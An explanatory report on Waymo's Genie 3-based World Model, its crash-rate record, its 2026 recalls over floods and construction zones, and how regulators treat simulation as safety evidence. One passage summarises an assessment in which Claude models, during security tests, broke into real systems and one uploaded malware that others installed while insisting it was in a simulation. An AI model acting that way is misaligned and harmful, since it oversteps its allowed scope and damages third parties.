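In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a network that generates driving scenes and changes them in response to the car's actions (Waymo, 2026). Waymo built it on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model. Genie 3 generates 24 frames a second as the user acts and keeps a scene consistent for minutes, according to the summary of a NeurIPS keynote titled *Genie 3*.

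Most driving simulators learn only from a company's own recordings, so they reflect what its cars have encountered. Genie 3 learned from a large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce camera images and lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses).

Engineers can change how the car drives in a simulation, for example to see whether it could safely have gone ahead in a recorded scene where it gave way. They can also rearrange the roads, traffic lights and other road users, or use a written prompt to change the weather or create a whole scene. The model can turn ordinary dashcam footage into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have received. A more efficient version handles longer scenes, which are harder to keep stable.

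Waymo says it aims to prepare its driving system for rare events before it encounters them on the road, and to test the system more rigorously. The examples at launch included a tornado, an elephant, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it.

The announcement gave no accuracy figures, and The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted the lack of benchmark results and independent evaluations. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether this model shares the faults that *WorldFailBench* found in other video models, such as understating how much a small change in a scene affects success. Accuracy is hardest to check in the rare scenes Waymo emphasises, such as tornadoes, because a fleet that has never encountered one has no recording to compare with the simulation.

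### Training and testing in simulation

Waymo uses simulation to train and test its driving policy. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two learning loops. In the first, the driving system drives in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. In the second, a program called the Critic identifies poor driving from real trips. Waymo generates better alternatives, trains the system on them, tests the retrained system in the simulator and releases it after a safety review.

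That account came two months before the World Model's launch. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) connects the two by linking to the World Model as an example of closed-loop simulation, in which other traffic reacts to what the car does. It lists testing, improvement and reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) among the uses. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) also describes the generated worlds as places to train. None of these accounts gives the share of training done in the World Model or the first software release that benefited from it.

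According to the 2025 post, Waymo derives the driving system, the simulator and the Critic from one network, the Waymo Foundation Model. All three could therefore make the same mistakes, such as misjudging traffic cones. Genie 3 learned from different data, which may reduce the risk of shared mistakes. A separate check in the car also compares each planned path with physical limits and traffic laws.

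Waymo does not treat simulation as a full substitute for road driving. It writes in the same post that "no amount of simulation" can replicate the range of situations its cars meet when they drive without a human driver.

### Crash rates against human drivers

Waymo publishes its crash record on a data hub. The latest version covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, up to June 2026. It includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

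| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The first row is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. The company plots 95% confidence intervals on graphs. If the human rate is exactly right, 3 crashes are compatible with a true reduction of about 85% to 99%. For injuries of any severity, Waymo had about 183 crashes instead of 1,024, and the range is about 79% to 85%.

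Robotaxi companies report even minor contact, which ordinary drivers often don't, so their raw crash counts are not directly comparable. For the human rate, Waymo's researchers use police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties. They exclude freeways and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human injury-crash rate, because a federal study estimated that 32% of these crashes are not reported to police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%, so the correction explains only a small part of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

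In the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues analysed 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. In the current figures, the gap between Waymo's cars and human drivers varies widely by type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. The gap was much smaller for rear-end crashes, at 88 compared with 169, and these made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The figures don't show how often the Waymo car was the one in front.

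The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It took federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes, and kept those an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Allowing for chance in a count of 64, the reduction could be between about 59% and 75%. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure.

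The IIHS results differed more between cities. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but the IIHS figure also includes some crashes that only damaged property. Both figures depend on which human miles the researchers chose for comparison.

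A common objection is that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and old cars without modern safety features. A study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, cited on the data hub, addresses the age of the cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. No comparable figure exists for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

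The comparison has other limits that are harder to remove. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day and includes hardly any driving in snow. Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to estimate a separate death rate, and it combines all its software releases in one total. The results may therefore not apply to other roads or to the latest software, but these limits are unlikely to explain such a large difference on the streets where Waymo operates.

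### Recalls over floods and construction zones

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo described the event to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Floodwater swept the car away in San Antonio, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*.

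The recall, filed on May 6, covered 3,791 driving systems. Waymo's interim fix restricted driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, partly by changing the cars' maps. It did not change how the cars make decisions about water. NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development.

CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Earlier that month, according to FOX 7 Austin, a Waymo car made the opposite error and blocked traffic in Austin, apparently because of water that human drivers in the next lane crossed without trouble. A fix that only made the cars more cautious around water would have made such blockages more common.

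The second recall concerned freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks six times in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. According to the report, the cars entered the construction zones because the driving system gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the zones, or both.

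Waymo filed this recall in June for 3,871 systems. Its new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car if it might be in one. Freeway service began to resume on June 25.

The problem recurred in November. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on November 5, and that another tried to get past police vehicles controlling traffic on a San Francisco freeway the next day. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

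On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

Waymo's earlier fix for how its cars behave around school buses may also have failed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a recall Waymo filed in December 2025 because its cars could stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. NHTSA is now examining whether the software update worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

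In its 2025 post, Waymo says it tests improvements in its simulator before releasing them. If it did so here, software that passed in simulation still made similar mistakes on the road. The recall reports don't describe the tests, so an outsider can't tell whether the simulated construction zones were unrealistic, too few or different from the ones the cars later encountered.

These events hardly affect Waymo's crash rates, which exclude freeways and count only crashes. A car that drives at speed through a construction zone without hitting anyone endangers the workers there but adds nothing to the injury rate.

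### A simulated flood and a real one

Waymo showed its World Model generating a flooded neighbourhood ten weeks before one of its cars drove into a real flood. So a company's simulator can produce convincing floods while its cars still handle some real floods dangerously.

The recall doesn't prove that Waymo's World Model was wrong, because nobody outside Waymo knows whether the car's software had trained on any simulated floods by April. The example shown at the model's launch also had still water in a cul-de-sac, while the recall concerned faster roads.

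If the software had practised on simulated floods, several faults could have produced the same result. The simulated water might have looked right but failed to carry a car away. The penalty for driving into the water might have been too small, so that the policy learned only to slow down. Or the simulated floods might all have been so deep that the policy learned nothing about doubtful cases.

According to the recall report, the car detected the water but selected the wrong response, which rules out a failure of detection as the explanation. The report leaves the field for the cause of the defect blank, so it doesn't show which of the other explanations is correct.

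A good response to the flood would not have proved that the World Model worked either, because Waymo could have achieved it with recordings of real floods, a hand-written rule or a weather restriction. A fair assessment would also need a count of the floods that Waymo's cars avoided, which its crash data don't include.

### Other operators

If companies that used learned simulators had lower crash rates than companies that didn't, that would be some evidence of a benefit. But the IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and no other company supplied its driverless mileage. There is therefore no IIHS crash rate for Wayve, a British developer that has built a series of learned driving simulators called GAIA.

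The IIHS found 50 crashes serious enough to report to the police for Cruise, another robotaxi company, and 10 for Amazon's Zoox. Ten crashes would match the human rate in the study over 2.5 million miles and Waymo's rate over about 7.8 million, so we can't tell how safe Zoox's cars are without knowing their mileage. Some of the crashes may also have happened while a person was supervising the car.

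Even with mileage data, a comparison between companies would be weak evidence about simulators, because the companies' cars have different sensors, drive in different places and follow different rules about when to stop for the weather.

### Why the record can't isolate the effect

Waymo's crash data compare its cars with human drivers. To measure the effect of the World Model, researchers would have to compare Waymo's cars with the same cars trained without it, and Waymo hasn't published that comparison.

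Much of the record also predates the model's launch. Waymo's earlier update, at 170 million miles, reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Those miles make up 63% of the June 2026 total, so most of the current record can't be the result of the model unless Waymo used it before announcing it in February. Waymo may have done so, but it had other simulators long before then.

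The reduction in injury crashes was still 82% in June. That figure is cumulative, so if the human rate was similar, the 101 million miles in between must also have had a reduction of about 82%. The headline rate therefore shows no improvement since the launch. This doesn't rule out an effect from the World Model, because new training takes time to reach the cars and more difficult driving could have hidden a gain.

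Waymo's reduction in serious-injury crashes rose from 92% to 95%, but the increase could easily be due to chance. At the earlier rate, Waymo would have had between 4 and 5 such crashes by June instead of 3.

A Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data, reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling. However, the IIHS notes that a 2025 rule change freed companies from reporting some minor incidents. If the analysis included minor crashes, the rate could have fallen without any change in how the cars drove.

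Waymo also made other changes in 2026. It kept cars away from roads that might flood, altered their maps, updated the software and gave remote staff more ways to help cars in construction zones. Keeping a car in the depot during a storm prevents storm crashes regardless of how its driving policy was trained. Any of these changes could reduce harm, and the crash totals don't show which ones did.

### A comparison that could isolate it

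Waymo could isolate the effect of training in the World Model by training one version of its driving policy there and another in the company's earlier simulators, using the same network, recordings and computing budget. Both versions would have to meet the normal standard for release.

Waymo would then randomly assign the versions to cars each day, in the same cities and with the same sensors, maps and weather rules. Reviewers would judge incidents without knowing which version was driving. The company would choose its measures of harm in advance and leave both versions unchanged until the test ended.

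The main difficulty is the number of miles the test would need. Suppose the ordinary version has injury crashes at Waymo's current rate of 0.67 per million miles, and the World Model halves that rate. Each version would need about 70 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Waymo's fleet drives roughly 4 million miles a week, so the test would take about eight months. If the World Model prevented only a fifth of injury crashes, each version would need about 530 million miles, and the test would take five years, which is longer than any company would freeze its software.

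Researchers could run a shorter test by counting events that are more frequent than injuries, such as hard braking, very close passes, or planned paths that the car's separate safety check rejects. They would need to show that these events predict injuries.

Staged trials would be even better for a hazard as rare as a flood. Engineers could drive both versions towards water of different depths on a closed track and record whether they stop, go round or drive in. They could repeat this with cones, closed lanes and an officer's hand signals. These trials would directly test whether practising in simulated scenes improves the response to real ones, though they wouldn't give an injury rate for ordinary driving.

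### Mistaking reality for a simulation

Simulation can also contribute to harm if a system treats the real world as simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real companies' computer systems during security tests. In these tests, which did not use learned world models, a model must break into another machine on a network to find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence to the contrary. When researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the targets were real, it usually continued,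 stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic attributes the behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness, but believes the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

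## What regulators and safety cases accept as evidence

Regulators of self-driving vehicles accept simulation as evidence of safety, but so far they also want to see the vehicle drive. Their rules mostly concern the finished driving system and the company's safety procedures. A manufacturer that trained its policy in a world model has to describe its methods, but it still has to show that the vehicle is safe.

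### The UN regulation

On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). UN Regulation 185 is binding in the countries that apply it, which are expected to include the EU, Japan and South Korea. A parallel text for other countries, including the United States and China, is a non-binding template. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both texts require a manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer does this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

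The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads. UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. The most detailed public account is *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* by Foretellix, a company that sells testing software. It quotes a paragraph under which assessors check whether the "combined coverage" of all three kinds of test is sufficient. Foretellix takes this to mean that one kind of test can justify or close a gap in another. On that reading, simulation can replace some physical tests, and assessors decide how many.

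Foretellix also writes that miles driven do not count as evidence under the regulation. This claim goes further than the paragraphs Foretellix quotes, which require manufacturers to set targets for covering the conditions the vehicle will meet but set no minimum mileage. According to the forum's session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass marks.

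### The EU's compulsory physical tests

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs EU approval of fully automated vehicles that operate in a set area, on a set route or in a car park. Manufacturers may use simulation, particularly for scenes that are hard to stage, but approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The approval authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, and simulation can't replace any of them.

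These tests take place on tracks and public roads. The car has to stay in its lane for at least five minutes, avoid a dummy pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, and avoid a dummy cyclist crossing at 15 km/h. It also has to handle roadworks marked by cones and officers directing traffic, two of the situations behind Waymo's recalls. The authority can skip scenarios the vehicle will never encounter and add others that it will. The test provisions set no minimum mileage. The European Commission (2026) amended the rules, replacing a diagram in the testing annex and revising suppliers' duties, among other changes.

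The compulsory tests show that a vehicle can handle a scene, but not how often it would fail. If the authority watches 20 runs and the car never hits the dummy, the true chance of a collision in that scene could still be as high as 14%. The regulation also requires evidence that the system will not increase overall risk compared with human-driven vehicles. Twenty runs can't establish that, so the manufacturer has to rely on its own simulations and road data.

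### The United States and China

The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. No federal rule therefore required track or road tests before release, limited the use of simulation or set a minimum mileage. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator investigates defects after the vehicles are on the road (Consumer Reports, 2026). In January, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) invited views on the UN template, including its provisions on test environments and safety cases. If the United States decides it can't adopt the template, it has to notify the UN forum in writing and explain why.

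California issues its own permits, and a company moves from testing with a safety driver to testing without one and then to deployment. In April 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each testing stage for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. The minimum would keep out companies with little road experience, but 50,000 miles is far too few to show that a car is safe. By the rule of three, driving that far without an injury crash would only rule out injury-crash rates above 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in Waymo's comparison.

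China told the UN forum that its national regulation builds on the draft template and adds more detailed provisions.

### Can the car stop for a child?

Under the EU regulation, a manufacturer that uses simulation has to pass a credibility assessment, a documented check that the simulation is accurate enough for the claim that rests on it. Take the claim that a car will stop for a child who steps out from behind a parked van. The distance the car needs is

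vt + v² / 2a,

where v is its speed, t the delay before it brakes and a its deceleration. At 30 km/h, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 9.1 metres. If the child appears 10.6 metres ahead, the simulated car stops about 1.5 metres short.

The manufacturer has to describe what the simulation is for, what it assumes and where it is known to be wrong. Here the purpose might be to estimate the distance between the car and the child on dry roads in daylight. An error could kill someone, so the simulator would be a clear candidate for a full assessment.

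In a hand-built simulator, an engineer can look up the friction of the road and the rule for when a van hides a child from view. Tran (2026), in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, points out that a general-purpose generative world model has no such engineered parts, because everything it has learned about physics and light is in the network's weights. The team would have to find the model's assumptions by experiment, for example by moving the van in small steps and checking that the child comes into view at the right moment each time.

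The manufacturer has to store every version of the simulator that produced evidence for approval, and trace each result to the version and settings used. If the simulator uses randomness, the manufacturer must be able to repeat a run exactly. A learned simulator can meet these requirements if the team saves its weights and the random numbers used in each run.

Showing that the data cover the claim is harder. An operator's recordings may contain thousands of parked vans but very few children running out from behind them, and probably no collisions with a child. The team can stage the scene with a dummy, but a dummy hesitates or turns back only if someone has programmed it to.

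Updates to a learned simulator are also a problem, because the regulation lets manufacturers carry over results from earlier assessments. This makes sense if engineers have changed only the rain in a hand-built simulator, since the brakes still work as before. But retraining a network on rainy footage could also change how its pedestrians move. In Singh's audit of a walking robot's simulator, 20 small updates ruined a copy, so a cautious authority would want the simulator compared with physical tests again after each retraining.

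Engineers check the calculations for programming faults and numerical errors, then vary the inputs to see which ones matter most. In this example, changing the deceleration by half a metre per second squared alters the stopping distance by less than 0.4 metres, while detecting the child 0.2 seconds later adds 1.7 metres. The team should therefore put most of its effort into getting the moment of detection right. Faultless code is weak evidence that a learned simulator is accurate, because the network may have learned the wrong behaviour. The network's individual weights have no physical meaning, so the team has to vary the scene instead of the weights.

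The team checks the simulation against physical tests by running the same scene in both. It compares when the car detects the test dummy, when the car starts to brake and where it stops on the track and in simulation. The team has to justify how large a difference it will accept.

The regulation allows manufacturers to validate the sensors, the surroundings and the vehicle separately. If a single network generates all three, separate validation may be impossible, and errors in one can cancel out errors in another. For example, a simulator that shows a child too early but makes the brakes too weak could give the right stopping point at 30 km/h but the wrong one at 20 km/h.

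A simulator trained on the operator's own data can miss the same hazards as the driving software, which has usually learned from the same recordings. If the recordings contain no children in fancy dress, the simulator may never generate one and the software may not recognise one, so the car can pass simulated tests despite the flaw. Track tests reveal the flaw only if they include a dummy in fancy dress.

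The manufacturer estimates the uncertainty in the inputs, the parameters and the structure of the model, works out how it affects the result, and adds a safety margin where needed. Suppose the track tests show that the simulator can detect the child up to 0.2 seconds too early. The real car would then need 10.8 metres to stop instead of 9.1, and would still be moving at about 6 km/h when it reached the child. One remedy is for the car to slow to 20 km/h beside parked vans. It would then stop about 4.5 metres short of the child, even with the later detection.

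The regulation suggests estimating uncertainty in the model's structure by comparing different modelling approaches. Comparing several networks trained on the same recordings is a poor way to do this, because they can all make the same mistake. A hand-built simulator would be a better comparison, since its errors have different causes.

The assessment ends by restricting the claim to the conditions in which the simulator can support approval. In the child example, these might be dry roads in daylight, speeds up to 30 km/h and the dummy sizes used on the track. Limits on speed and rain are easy to specify, but a network may also fail because of a reflection on the van or an unusual pushchair, and nobody can list every such feature in advance.

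The car must still take the physical tests even if the simulator passes every step. Two of the tests listed in the EU regulation involve a pedestrian who is hidden at first. In one, a stationary dummy comes into view when the vehicle ahead swerves around it. In the other, a hidden dummy moves across the car's path, but only in a parking facility. To cover a child who steps out on an ordinary street, the authority would have to request an additional scene or rely on the manufacturer's evidence.

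### Standards for the simulator

In October 2026, ISO (2026) published a specification for qualifying virtual test environments for automated driving. It covers closed-loop tests and open-loop tests, in which the simulated traffic doesn't respond to the car, but not the validation of individual simulation models. Separating the environment from its models works for a simulator assembled from separate parts, but a world model that generates the whole scene is both. A manufacturer could qualify a world model as an environment and still have to show by other means that it correctly predicts how children move.

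The UN's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, published on GlobalAutoRegs, also addresses the credibility of simulations. The separate UN rule on driver-assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, has one annex on physical tests and another on the credibility of virtual tests.

### Waymo's safety case and its virtual driver

Waymo set out its approach to a safety case in 2023, arguing that no unreasonable risk remains from the design of the vehicle and its systems, the way the car drives, or the daily running of the service. Simulation matters most for the way the car drives. The collision-avoidance tests Waymo described in 2022 run entirely in simulation, but engineers build many of the scenes from sensor data recorded on a test track or public roads. They choose the scenes using human crash records, the company's test driving, and expert knowledge of the area.

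The physical data therefore mainly supply the scenes, and the simulator produces the test results. This lets Waymo run far more tests than it could on a track, including collisions that nobody could stage with people. But the results then depend on how accurately the simulator continues a scene once the car behaves differently than it did in the recording.

Waymo judged whether the car did well enough by comparing it with a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the road. In June 2026, the company introduced another virtual human driver, called ReD, which it likened to a behavioral crash dummy (Dent, 2026, *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis*).

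A virtual driver could give a precise meaning to the UN's "competent and careful" human. Consumer Reports objects that this standard is insufficient without objective criteria that a manufacturer can certify against and a regulator can check. But the result depends on how the virtual driver behaves. If it approaches the van at 30 km/h and takes one second to brake, it hits the child at about 22 km/h, so an automated car that hits the child at 6 km/h counts as safer. If it anticipates the danger and slows to 20 km/h beside the van, it stops almost 3 metres short of the child, and the same automated car fails. Only the second virtual driver is careful in the ordinary sense, although both pay attention. A regulator should therefore examine the virtual driver as closely as the simulator, particularly if the manufacturer built both.

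### Objections and replies

In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026), a researcher at the University of York, argues that predicting well is different from assuring safety. A world model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety case has to explain what happens to a particular car when visibility gets worse and when it should stop driving. Zou notes that operating assumptions, limits on uncertainty and causal relationships are usually not part of the model.

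The objection is weaker for the car's own actions, because a world model trained on many different actions can predict what follows if the car brakes instead of swerving, and engineers can check that prediction on a track. It is stronger for changes that the recordings don't contain, such as a dirty sensor on a foggy night. Zou still expects research on world models to be essential to future systems.

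Some developers reply that a world model can make a system easier to inspect. Tran reports that Nabla, a clinical AI company that works with a world-model developer, expects such systems to reason over an explicit internal state and leave a trail that a regulator could audit. But Tran also explains that these models predict abstract lists of numbers, which become readable only when connected to a particular task. A record of those numbers would show that the system's prediction had changed, but an auditor would need further tools to learn whether the system had detected a child. Nabla's argument also concerns medicine, and nobody has yet shown that it holds for driving.

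Foretellix responds to doubts about simulation by measuring how much of the vehicle's operating conditions the tests cover. Low coverage would show that a manufacturer had run a million tests but only on easy scenes. The measurement can't detect a danger missing from the list of conditions, and it doesn't show whether the simulator reproduced each scene accurately.

The sharpest disagreement is over who checks the evidence. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, a safety case could become a manufacturer's unreviewed statement about itself. Independent assessment matters more for a learned simulator, because an outsider can't judge it from its documentation alone. An assessor would need access to the model, recordings the manufacturer did not use for training, and time on a test track. The EU regulation lets authorities run physical tests of the complete simulation tool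 but doesn't require them to.

### Checking the evidence after release

The EU regulation also provides a way to discover that a simulation was wrong. Manufacturers must notify authorities without delay of any collision that injures someone badly enough to need medical help. They must also report every year on how the system performs and show that its record is consistent with the assessment made before release. If the simulator predicted that the car would nearly always stop for pedestrians and the real cars often don't, the annual report should reveal it. For rare accidents, though, the error could take years to show up, and people could die in the meantime.

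In the United States, NHTSA is seeking to renew and streamline its crash-reporting requirement. Consumer Reports wants companies to report the miles they drive as well.

The FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the UN rules a beginning rather than a "definitive validation of this technology" (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

### Robots outside the driving rules

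The EU regulation and the ISO specification apply only to road vehicles, not to warehouse robots or humanoids. A robot maker could still follow the same steps, and comparing the simulation with physical tests would often be cheaper than for a car, because a warehouse is easier to close off than a street. But a robot that hands someone a box or helps a patient out of bed has to touch people safely, whereas a car should never touch a pedestrian. The robot's maker would therefore need to validate the simulated force of each contact as well as the distance at which the robot stops.
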